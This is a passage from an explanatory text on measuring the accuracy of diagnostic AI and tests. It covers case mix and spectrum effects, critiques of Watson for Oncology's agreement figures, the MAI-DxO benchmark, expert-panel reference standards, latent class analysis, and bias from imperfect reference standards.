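The rate for each condition isn't enough either, because it leaves out which wrong diagnoses the tool gives. Suppose the tool diagnoses psoriasis whenever it gets eczema wrong. In the balanced test set, it gives 98 correct psoriasis diagnoses and 50 wrong ones, ignoring its few other errors, so about two thirds are right. Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, 600 have eczema, and the tool diagnoses 300 of them with psoriasis. If the other nine conditions are equally common, about 44 patients have psoriasis, and the tool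 recognises 43 or 44 of them. Only 13% of its psoriasis diagnoses are now right, although it still recognises 98% of psoriasis cases. Developers can let readers check for this by publishing a confusion matrix, the full grid of the specialist's diagnoses against the tool's.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

Reweighting by condition assumes that the eczema cases in the test set resemble those in the clinic, but they often don't. Research collections tend to hold cases that someone thought worth photographing or that a hospital had already confirmed, and these are usually the obvious ones. The comparison group may be healthy volunteers.

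The next table describes a hypothetical tool that does well on severe disease and on healthy people, and less well on cases in between. The last two columns give the share of each group in a research test set and in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease.

| Group | Tool is right | Share of test set | Share of clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 95% | 50% | 2% |
| Moderate disease | 75% | 0% | 3% |
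| Mild disease | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| A different disease with similar symptoms | 80% | 0% | 45% |
| Healthy | 98% | 50% | 45% |

In the test set, the tool has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 98% and an agreement of 96.5%. In the clinic, its sensitivity falls to 66.5%, because half of the ill patients have mild disease. Its specificity falls to 89%, because half of the people without the disease have something that resembles it. Agreement falls to 87%, and the positive predictive value falls most, from 98% to 40%.

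A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on how ill the ill people are and how easy the others are to tell apart from them. These patient characteristics usually change when a tool moves to a different clinic, and a change in prevalence is often a sign that they have. Epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect. Textbooks often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed at any prevalence, which is true only if these characteristics stay the same.

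In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues estimated how much the mix of patients affects a test's reported accuracy, in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*. They compared studies of the same medical tests that had used different designs. Studies that compared known patients with a separate healthy group reported a diagnostic odds ratio about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in an ill person divided by the odds in a well one. Tripling it would raise a test's reported sensitivity and specificity from 80% each to about 87% each. The studies predate modern AI, but the bias arises in the same way whether a laboratory or a program produces the result.

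### Watson for Oncology

Agreement figures for IBM's Watson for Oncology changed with the patients and with the method of counting. The program recommended cancer treatments rather than diagnoses, so its answers could not be checked against a biopsy, and agreement with doctors was the natural measure. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. For each patient, the program sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

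Oncologists at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, ran the program on 638 cases of breast cancer that they had already treated. They compared its output with the decisions of their tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 oncologists who met every week to discuss cases. S. P. Somashekhar, who led the study, presented the results at a conference in San Antonio in December 2016. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* (2016) reported them like this:

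| Patients | Agreement with the tumour board |
|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| Non-metastatic cancer | nearly 80% |
| Metastatic cancer (spread to other parts of the body) | 45% |
| Triple-negative cancer | 68% |
| HER2-negative cancer | 35% |

HER2 is a protein that several breast cancer drugs target. HER2-negative tumours have little of it, and triple-negative tumours also lack the two hormone receptors that other drugs act on.

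These figures can't all come from one analysis. Every patient's cancer either has spread or hasn't, so the overall rate must be a weighted average of the second and third rows, which lies between 45% and 80% and cannot be 90%. *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* (Monegain, 2016) reports that the subgroup rates come from a separate, retrospective analysis in which overall agreement was 73%.

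Of the 638 patients in the conference abstract by Somashekhar, Kumarc and Rauthan (2017), 514 had localised cancer and 124 had metastatic cancer. Agreement rates of 80% for the first group and 45% for the second give about 467 agreements, or 73% of the total. A reader who saw only the 90% figure would not know that, in the other analysis, the program and the board disagreed on more than half of the metastatic cases.

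The same two rates can be used to predict agreement at other hospitals. Agreement would be about 78% at a hospital where 5% of patients have metastatic cancer, and about 59% at a referral centre where 60% do. The second prediction is imprecise because the metastatic rate is based on only 124 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 54%.

The 35% agreement for HER2-negative cancer is harder to explain. Roughly four in five breast cancers are HER2-negative. Even if the program agreed with the board on every other patient, overall agreement could have reached 73% only if HER2-negative patients were at most about two fifths of the group. Triple-negative cancers, which are HER2-negative by definition, also had a higher rate, 68%. The 35% probably describes a narrower group or uses a stricter definition of agreement. Neither news report makes clear which, so the figure is best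 left out of any calculation.

Somashekhar was not surprised by the difference between the two tumour types. Doctors have fewer treatments to choose from for triple-negative cancer, and more options lead to more disagreement. If that is right, some of the variation has little to do with how good the program's advice was. Two advisers choosing between two treatments will agree more often than two choosing among ten, whatever their skill.

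#### The 93% figure

The full paper, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), reported 93% agreement on the 638 cases. Agreement was lower for stage I cancer, the earliest invasive stage, and for stage IV, which is metastatic, than for stages II and III. It was also lower in most age groups than in patients under 45. Unlike the 2016 reports, the paper found that receptor status made no difference.

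Enrico Coiera, an Australian health informatics researcher, criticised the paper soon afterwards in *Journal Review* (2018). He showed that 93% was the last of three figures, each based on a looser definition of agreement than the one before.

| What counted as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|
| The program "recommended" the board's treatment | 46% |
| It "recommended" the treatment or listed it "for consideration" | 73% |
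| The same, after the board looked again at the cases of disagreement | 93% |

The increase from 46% to 73% depends on the length of the "for consideration" list, which Coiera could not find in the paper. A program that listed ten treatments for every patient would often include the one the board had chosen. Coiera suggested reporting how far down the list the board's choice appeared.

A second review raised the agreement rate from 73% to 93%. The board had made some of its decisions in 2014 and 2015, before certain drugs and guidelines were available, while the program gave its advice in 2016. So the board reconsidered the roughly 172 cases where the two had differed, without knowing the program's answers, and about 127 of these became agreements. Allowing for new drugs is reasonable, but the board did not reconsider the 466 or so cases where it had already agreed with the program, and some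 of those might have become disagreements. Coiera pointed out that under this procedure the rate could rise or stay the same but never fall, and regarded 73% as the highest figure a reader could trust.

Several of Coiera's objections concern the patients. The study left out four uncommon types of breast cancer because IBM had not trained the program on them, and neither the abstract nor the results section mentioned this. The 93% therefore applies only to the types the program was trained on. All the patients came from one hospital, and the paper did not say how they compared with breast cancer patients elsewhere. The sample also had few stage I cancers, and stage I was one of the two stages where agreement was lower. Countries that screen healthy women by mammography find many more cancers at that stage, so a hospital there could expect a lower agreement rate than Manipal's.

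Two senior oncology trainees read each patient's file and typed in the details the program needed. The researchers did not test whether the two would have entered the same details for the same patient. Coiera suspected that picking out the relevant facts was the harder part of the job.

Somashekhar and colleagues concluded that the program might help hospitals with few breast cancer specialists. Coiera replied that the study had no data on whether the program's advice changed doctors' decisions or whether any change helped patients. The objection seems right, and the exclusions make it stronger, because a hospital without specialists has nobody to notice when a patient has a tumour type that the program doesn't cover.

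#### The Chinese study and the end of the product

Na Zhou and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2019, *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*. It covered 362 patients with seven kinds of cancer. As in the Manipal study, a treatment counted as a match if the program had put it in either of its first two groups. Agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer, a little above 80% for lung and breast cancer, 74% for rectal cancer, 64% for both colon and cervical cancer, and 12% for stomach cancer.

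With rates this far apart, a pooled figure reflects the hospital's mix of patients more than the program. A hospital with equal numbers of ovarian and stomach cancers would report 54%, and other proportions could give almost any figure between 12% and 96%. Zhou and colleagues thought the disagreements arose mainly because China and the United States differ in which cancers are common and which drugs doctors use. If so, a low rate may reflect only the difference between the American specialists who trained the program and the Chinese specialists who judged it, and doesn't show that its advice was bad.

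In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the program. According to the documents, IBM had trained it on a small number of invented cases rather than real patients' records. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health, the division behind the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

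### MAI-DxO and the hard, solved case

Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a system in which AI models act as a panel of doctors working on one case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, measured the system's accuracy against known diagnoses, whereas the Watson studies measured agreement with doctors. Doctors took the same test for comparison. The choice of patients still affects the result.

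Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe their benchmark on the page *SDBench*. The system receives a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, replies from the full case file, and makes up a realistic result if the system orders a test the patient never had. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the recorded one, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

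Most of the publicity has been about 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They come from a long-running series in which doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital work through a difficult patient whose diagnosis their colleagues have already established. Such cases get into print because they are instructive, and Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, calls them "highly unusual and confusing". The second set uses hospital records of emergency patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores for both:

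| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult published cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone. They scored 11 points higher on the ordinary cases than on the journal cases, while the system's score hardly changed, and its lead over them shrank from 47 points to 33. Part of the larger gap comes from how journals select cases. Editors look for patients who puzzled their doctors, so these cases are bound to be hard for doctors, and an AI system that finds different things difficult will have an advantage on them.

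The system's lead over doctors also depended on what the doctors were allowed to use. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which first announced the system in June 2025, reported a score of up to 85% on the same 304 cases, over four times the physicians' rate. The published score is 2.3 times that of doctors who could look things up. The researchers had acknowledged that the 2025 version of the benchmark used only complex teaching cases, and the emergency set partly addresses that criticism.

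The two sets together are good evidence that the system can diagnose patients who have an identifiable disease, including some very rare ones, by choosing its own questions and tests. This is harder than picking from a multiple-choice list, and its 80% score on the emergency cases makes it unlikely that the system is good only at puzzle-like cases.

The benchmark does not measure how the system handles people who have little or nothing wrong with them. Every published case ends in a diagnosis. The emergency set, according to Lapid, comes from a database of admissions, and doctors mostly admit people who are ill. Without a group of healthy people, there are no false alarms to count, so specificity cannot be calculated.

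Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor, of whom 100 have a serious disease and 900 have something that will clear up without treatment. The system names the right disease in 83 of the 100. If it also diagnoses a serious disease in 1% of the other 900, that is nine false alarms, and 90% of its serious diagnoses are correct. If it does so in 10% of them, that is 90 false alarms, and only 48% are correct. A benchmark that includes only patients with a serious disease would give the system the same score in both cases, because it doesn't test whether the system can recognize that a patient has nothing serious.

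The cost figures have the same limit. In a cheaper configuration, the system scored 81% on the difficult cases at less than half the estimated testing cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Those savings were on patients who needed a lot of tests, whereas the expensive mistake in a waiting room would be ordering scans for people who need none.

Other researchers have tested AI on more ordinary patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study included real cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model did as well as the doctors, and often better.

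Microsoft plans its own study at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients in the emergency waiting room will talk to MAI-DxO. Some of them will have minor complaints, so the study could fill the gap in the benchmark. But the researchers intend to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Unless they also learn what each patient turned out to have, the result will again be a rate of agreement with doctors.

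## How specialists' opinions are combined into a reference standard

When several specialists judge the same case, they often disagree, so researchers need a rule for turning their answers into one label. They can rely on a single specialist, count votes, ask a senior colleague to settle disagreements, or have the specialists discuss each disputed case until they agree. They can also estimate the right answers with a statistical model. Each rule produces somewhat different labels, so a tool's score can depend on which rule is used.

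Researchers often do not fully report how they combined specialists' opinions. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which a panel of experts decided the final diagnosis. Only 29 explained how the panel handled disagreements, and 67 left out information needed to repeat the procedure. Of the 63 studies that gave the size of the panel, 29 used two people, who cannot form a majority when they disagree.

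Diabetic retinopathy is useful for comparing the rules because researchers have tried most of them on it. The disease damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in people with diabetes. Doctors screen for it by photographing the retina and grading the disease as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The earliest sign is a microaneurysm, a bulge in a tiny blood vessel that looks like a red dot.

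### One specialist or a majority vote

In the simplest method, one specialist reads each case, and that reading becomes the label. This takes little specialist time, but if the specialist misses a lesion, the case enters the reference standard as healthy.

For a majority vote, three or more specialists grade each case without seeing one another's answers, and the label is whatever most of them chose. Voting helps when the specialists make different mistakes. If three graders each detect a disease with probability *p*, and their misses are unrelated, the vote detects it with probability

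*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

| Each grader's sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the majority vote | 97% | 84% | 35% |

The last column shows that a majority vote does worse than a single grader when a sign is so faint that each grader notices it less than half the time, because at least two of the three will usually miss it and outvote any grader who saw it. If all three always miss the same cases, voting changes nothing.

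A vote can also fail to produce a majority. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three retina specialists in Poland with no special training in grading each gave a different grade to 28 of 670 eyes, and those grades had to be settled another way. The specialists were unanimous on 385 eyes, 98% of which they graded "no retinopathy". All three agreed on the severity of only two of the 36 patients with more than mild disease.

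With two raters, a majority vote ties whenever they disagree. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), the majority-vote method labels such ties "uncertain". This records the disagreement, but a tool that can only answer yes or no cannot match the reference standard on those cases.

### A senior arbiter or discussion until consensus

In adjudication, experts revisit the cases they disagree on until they settle on one label. In the quicker version, two specialists grade every case independently. If they agree, their answer is the label, and if they differ, a third, usually more senior specialist decides. The third specialist reads only the disputed cases, but that one person's habits then determine the labels of many of the hardest cases.

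In the fuller version, three or more specialists grade every case independently, then discuss each disagreement until they all agree on a grade. This takes much longer, but it gives an outvoted specialist the chance to point out a lesion that the others overlooked.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much this changes. Their algorithm, from Google Research, is now several generations old, but the comparison of grading methods doesn't depend on the algorithm. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 retinal photographs from screening clinics, then discussed every photograph on which they had differed, partly in live sessions, until they reached full consensus. Three ophthalmologists (eye doctors without the extra training in retinal disease) graded the same photographs separately and took no part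 in the discussion.

In the final consensus, 1,813 photographs had a retinopathy grade, and 210 of them were graded moderate or worse. The next table compares the graders' earlier, independent answers with that consensus.

| Grader | Sensitivity for moderate or worse disease | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Retina specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Retina specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
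| Majority vote of the retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority vote of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Before the discussion, each specialist missed between 18% and 26% of the photographs that they all later called moderate or worse. Their majority vote missed 25 of these 210 photographs, and for 22 of the 25 the vote was "no retinopathy". The vote and the consensus still agreed on whether the retinopathy was moderate or worse for 98% of all the photographs, because most patients were healthy.

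The ophthalmologists' results fit the formula for independent errors well. Each found about three quarters of the diseased photographs, and their vote found 84%.

Discussion raised 97 grades and lowered 16, probably because a microaneurysm is easy to check once somebody has pointed it out. If only one specialist saw it at first, they could convince the other two.

#### Why the graders had differed

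A retina specialist later examined the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus, and gave a probable reason for each. The most common reason, in 69 photographs, was a missed microaneurysm. In another 39, the disagreement was about whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the camera lens. The ophthalmologists had chosen the higher grade in 33 of those 39.

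Krause and colleagues describe similar causes for the retina specialists' disagreements. Lens artefacts resembled microaneurysms, and the specialists could not always tell a microaneurysm from a small bleed, a distinction that alone can decide whether disease is graded mild or moderate. The official definitions were also unclear in places, for example on whether a photograph with many small bleeds showed moderate or severe disease. The three specialists agreed on more exact definitions as they worked, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. A clinic that compared the algorithm with its own doctors could therefore expect lower agreement.

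#### The effect on the algorithm's score

Krause and colleagues also used both standards to measure how much they had improved an earlier algorithm. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an algorithm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased photograph than to a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For moderate or worse disease the results were:

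| Algorithm | AUC against the majority vote | AUC against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier design with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New design | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new algorithm scored the same under both standards, but the improvement was 0.034 under one and 0.044 under the other. The abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives a starting score of 0.934, which makes the improvement 0.052.

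The choice of standard mattered more for mild disease. When the researchers gave the algorithm sharper images, its AUC for mild or worse disease rose by only about 0.01 against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. The earlier algorithm had used images so small that a microaneurysm could occupy a pixel or less, and sharper images made these lesions detectable. But the majority vote had labelled 58 of the 125 mild cases "no retinopathy", so when the algorithm correctly detected disease in one of those photographs, it was counted as a false alarm. A developer with only the majority labels might have concluded that sharper images were hardly worth the extra computing.

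Krause and colleagues had adjusted the new algorithm on 3,737 other photographs graded by the same adjudication method. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the specialists' conventions rather than from getting better at finding disease.

### Whether a repeatable consensus is correct

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how experts label errors in chatbots' medical answers, notes that people often adjudicate only once and treat the result as final. Some researchers have repeated the process with different people, because a consensus that depended on who took part would be a poor standard.

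Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, using software that passed each disputed photograph from one specialist to the next until they agreed. Two of the remote panels also filled in a structured form describing the features they saw. Each remote panel's agreement with the in-person panel was between 0.92 and 0.96, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which gives near misses most of the credit of an exact match. The panels with the form needed fewer rounds to agree.

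This is good evidence that the method is repeatable, but panels with a weighted kappa above 0.9 can still disagree in ways that matter to patients. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the specialists' majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with their consensus but missed 12% of the moderate or worse cases. The remote panels may have disagreed less at that threshold, but we can't tell from the kappa alone.

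Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, compared three grading methods at a reading centre in Wisconsin, where trained staff grade photographs for clinical trials. Readers with more than ten years' experience graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale by each method: a single reader, two readers with a senior arbiter, and a majority vote of three or more. They then repeated the whole process. Weighted kappa between the two rounds was above 0.8 for all three methods and highest for majority vote. But majority vote left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two methods. If those eyes were the difficult ones, leaving them out would have raised its kappa. Domalpally and colleagues recommended two readers with an arbiter as the gold standard.

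That recommendation is based on repeatability and on how many eyes each method could grade. The test had no independent evidence of how diseased each eye was, so it could not show which method was most accurate.

#### Mistakes that everyone shares

In the study by Krause and colleagues, the three retina specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed about. If all three had overlooked the same lesion, the photograph was classed as healthy, and the miss did not count against any of them. If their misses were unrelated, this would happen to only about 1% of diseased photographs. If all three tended to miss the faintest lesions, it would happen more often, and their published sensitivities would be too high.

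Panels can also agree because they follow the same convention. Diabetes can cause swelling at the centre of the retina, and graders often infer it from hard exudates, yellowish deposits left by leaking vessels. Some of the specialists counted deposits within two disc diameters (widths of the optic nerve head) of the centre, but the study's protocol for its test photographs allowed only one, and the specialists adopted that rule. The rule for the photographs used to adjust the algorithm, however, was two disc diameters. A patient with a deposit one and a half disc diameters from the centre would therefore need a referral according to one set of labels but not the other, although both sets reflect full consensus.

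A flat photograph doesn't show swelling directly, either. Krause and colleagues acknowledged that a proper diagnosis generally needs stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Like dentists reading ordinary X-rays, specialists cannot recover information missing from the image by discussing it further. Researchers have checked panels' readings of lung nodules against pathology, but screening programmes don't take tissue from the retina.

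Different panels may also grade more or less strictly. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a new panel of radiologists who regraded knee X-rays from a research collection for osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 4. Of 25 images originally graded 0, the panel moved 14 to grade 1 and five to grade 2 or above. Of 25 originally graded 2 or above, it moved nine down to grade 1. The new panel may have corrected mistakes, but the data cannot rule out that it only set different boundaries between grades.

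#### Dominant voices

Bertens and colleagues note that panel members influence one another, for better or worse, and that nobody has established whether group discussion is better than combining separate judgements. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a panel of three in which one member felt that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion, even though the organisers had used a facilitator to make sure everyone could speak. The paper also cites earlier research in which a majority decision after individual assessment was about as accurate as a forced consensus.

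Those panels were diagnosing syndromes from many kinds of information. Discussion may work better for photographs, because a specialist can point to a red dot and the others can look at it. When the evidence is a patient's history and a dozen test results, senior or confident members probably have more influence. Recording each member's answer before the meeting takes little effort and lets researchers check afterwards how often one person changed everyone else's mind.

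### Estimating the right answers statistically

Latent class analysis combines raters' answers without requiring them to discuss the cases. It treats the true state of each case as unseen ("latent") and uses the pattern of answers to estimate the condition's prevalence and each rater's error rates at the same time.

If three raters each answer yes or no, there are seven unknowns: the prevalence, and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The answers can form eight patterns. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns. Two raters would provide three numbers for five unknowns, and four raters would provide 15 for nine.

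The calculation needs one more assumption, that raters make their errors independently once the true state is fixed. The share of cases that raters 1 and 2 both call positive is then

prevalence × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂)

where *Se* and *Sp* are each rater's sensitivity and specificity. There is one equation like this for each rater alone, one for each pair and one for all three together, which makes seven equations for the seven unknowns. They have two mirror-image solutions, as *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* explains, because swapping "ill" and "well" throughout fits the data equally well. Researchers choose the one in which the raters are right more often than wrong.

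The Dawid–Skene method extends this to any number of categories. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from conflicting records, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes it as a workhorse for combining labels from many people. Each rater gets a full table of errors showing, for example, how often that person calls a moderate case mild. The calculation goes like this:

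1. Give each case a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Use these labels to estimate the prevalence of each category and each rater's table of errors.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each category for every case, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For three raters and five grades, this means estimating 64 unknowns from 124 independent numbers. Still, rare grades supply little data. The retinopathy set had only 16 proliferative cases from which to estimate how each grader rates such cases.

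#### When raters share errors

The independence assumption often fails, because a faint lesion is hard for every specialist to see. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show the consequences with three hearing tests on 666 subjects. They could check the model's estimates against a gold standard for hearing impairment.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity | 84% | 76% | 90% |
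| True sensitivity | 66% | 63% | 75% |
| Estimated specificity | 87% | 87% | 69% |
| True specificity | 60% | 64% | 46% |

The model also estimated the prevalence at 54%, when it was 42%. Tests 1 and 2 were both positive in 35% of subjects, but given their true accuracy, this would have happened in only about 26% if their errors had been unrelated. Some of the extra agreement came from shared errors, but the model treated all of it as evidence of accuracy.

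The individual labels were wrong too. For someone with positive results on tests 1 and 3 and a negative result on test 2, the model compares two probabilities:

- impaired: 0.536 × 0.841 × 0.238 × 0.898 = 0.096
- not impaired: 0.464 × 0.129 × 0.867 × 0.312 = 0.016

The probability of impairment is then 0.096 / 0.112, or 86%. In fact, 28 of the 75 people with these results (37%) were impaired.

A majority vote of the three tests had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 58%, hardly better than a single test. Three raters who always gave the same answer would appear perfect in a latent class analysis, however often they were wrong. A tool trained on specialists' labels is likely to share their errors, so counting it as another rater would tend to make both the tool and the specialists look more accurate than they are.

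With three raters, the model has seven equations for seven unknowns, so it can usually fit the observed patterns exactly whether or not the raters' errors are independent. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the errors are independent. For this reason, Pepe and Janes cautioned strongly against latent class analysis when only three tests are available. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes more mildly that researchers must carefully justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

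Adding raters helps less than one might expect. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which shared errors in ill people. Standard checks for this dependence identified the right pair in only 10% to 12% of cases and flagged the two independent tests as dependent in 50% to 65%. The median overestimate of the dependent tests' sensitivity was 9 percentage points.

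*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the bias was generally small even when a shared influence on two tests was moderately strong. Models that allow for dependence can reduce the bias. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend using them even when researchers are unsure whether the tests depend on each other. In simulations, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements when the researcher knew which tests shared errors. Without that knowledge, the method did reasonably well in simple cases but often failed to settle on an answer in complex ones.

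Specialists reading the same photographs normally make some of the same errors. Latent class analysis can still identify a grader whose readings differ from the others', but it cannot detect a lesion that none of them can see.

### What authors should report

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025), by Sounderajah and colleagues, is the AI version of the STARD guideline. It builds on the 30 items of STARD 2015. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, these ask authors to state:

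- which reference standard they used and how they applied it
- how they defined the cut-offs or categories of results
- whether the people reading the tests were masked, meaning that they did not know the other results
- how they handled missing data.

For a panel, the first item needs a long answer. Much of what Bertens and colleagues suggest reporting matches what the FDA asks of companies that make detection software. Bertens and colleagues also suggest reporting whether the members judged each case alone before meeting, how often they disagreed, and whether anyone repeated part of the process to test its reproducibility. The phrase "consensus diagnosis" gives almost none of this information, and Bertens and colleagues often could not tell whether authors meant a particular way of reaching agreement or simply that a panel had made the diagnosis.

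## What happens to measured accuracy when the reference standard makes mistakes

Researchers score a tool by comparing its answers with those of the reference standard. Mistakes in the standard can therefore lower or raise the tool's score, depending mostly on whether the tool tends to make the same mistakes.

### When the errors are unrelated

Suppose a specialist's readings are the reference standard for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the target condition. The specialist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

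| | Specialist positive | Specialist negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Well | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose a perfect tool flags all 100 ill people and nobody else. It flags only 90 of the 135 people the specialist called ill, because the other 45 are well. Those 45 count as misses, so the tool's apparent sensitivity is 66.7%, although its true sensitivity is 100%. It clears 855 of the 865 people the specialist called well. The other ten are ill people the specialist overlooked, and they count as false alarms, so the tool's apparent specificity is 98.8%.

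The same counting works for any tool if its errors are independent of the specialist's. This means that among ill people, the specialist's being right or wrong tells us nothing about whether the tool is right, and the same holds among well people. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the general formulas. With *p* for prevalence, and *t* and *r* marking the true rates of the tool and the reference standard, they are:

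apparent sensitivity = (*p* × *Se*ₜ × *Se*ᵣ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*ₜ)(1 − *Sp*ᵣ)) / (*p* × *Se*ᵣ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*ᵣ))

apparent specificity = (*p*(1 − *Se*ₜ)(1 − *Se*ᵣ) + (1 − *p*) × *Sp*ₜ × *Sp*ᵣ) / (*p*(1 − *Se*ᵣ) + (1 − *p*) × *Sp*ᵣ)

The denominator of the first formula is the share of patients who are positive by the reference standard. The numerator is the share who are positive by both the reference standard and the AI tool, made up of ill patients and well patients whose two results are both wrong. The second formula does the same for negatives.

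The first formula can be rearranged to show how much sensitivity the tool appears to lose:

loss = (share of the reference standard's positives who are well) × (*Se*ₜ + *Sp*ₜ − 1)

The last bracket (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the disease, so measured sensitivity falls more for better tools. In the example, a third of the patients the specialist calls positive don't have the disease, so a perfect tool's measured sensitivity falls by 33 points, to 67%. For a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it falls by 0.7 × 33, or 23 points, to 57%. The true difference in sensitivity between the two tools is 20 points, but the measured difference is only 10.

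The loss of sensitivity disappears only if the reference standard never gives a false alarm, and the loss of specificity only if it never misses a case. Both losses also depend on prevalence. The next table shows how the perfect tool would score against the same specialist in different groups of patients.

| Prevalence | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sensitivity | 15% | 67% | 95% | 99% |
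| Apparent specificity | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 51% |
| Agreement with the specialist | 95% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The bottom row is the specialist's own accuracy, because a perfect tool agrees with a specialist exactly as often as the specialist is right. A tool can have a higher concordance rate only if it repeats some of the specialist's mistakes.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied the same effect for labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. They simulated 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 10% and a perfect diagnostic tool. Labels with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity made the tool's sensitivity appear to be about 53%. The paper's abstract gives that figure for a specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% at that specificity. At 90% prevalence the problem was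 reversed, and labels that missed a tenth of the ill people cut the tool's apparent specificity to 53%.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, pointed out that researchers overestimate a computer's diagnostic errors when they take a physician's diagnosis as correct, and cited a 1971 study of lung disease as an example. The same problem affects laboratory tests. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* examined five tests for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, on samples from 623 patients. One was the usual standard, a culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacteria, and it had only moderate sensitivity. Judging the other four tests against the culture made them all look less accurate than they were, including two with an estimated sensitivity and specificity of 97% or more.

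### When the tool repeats the reference standard's mistakes

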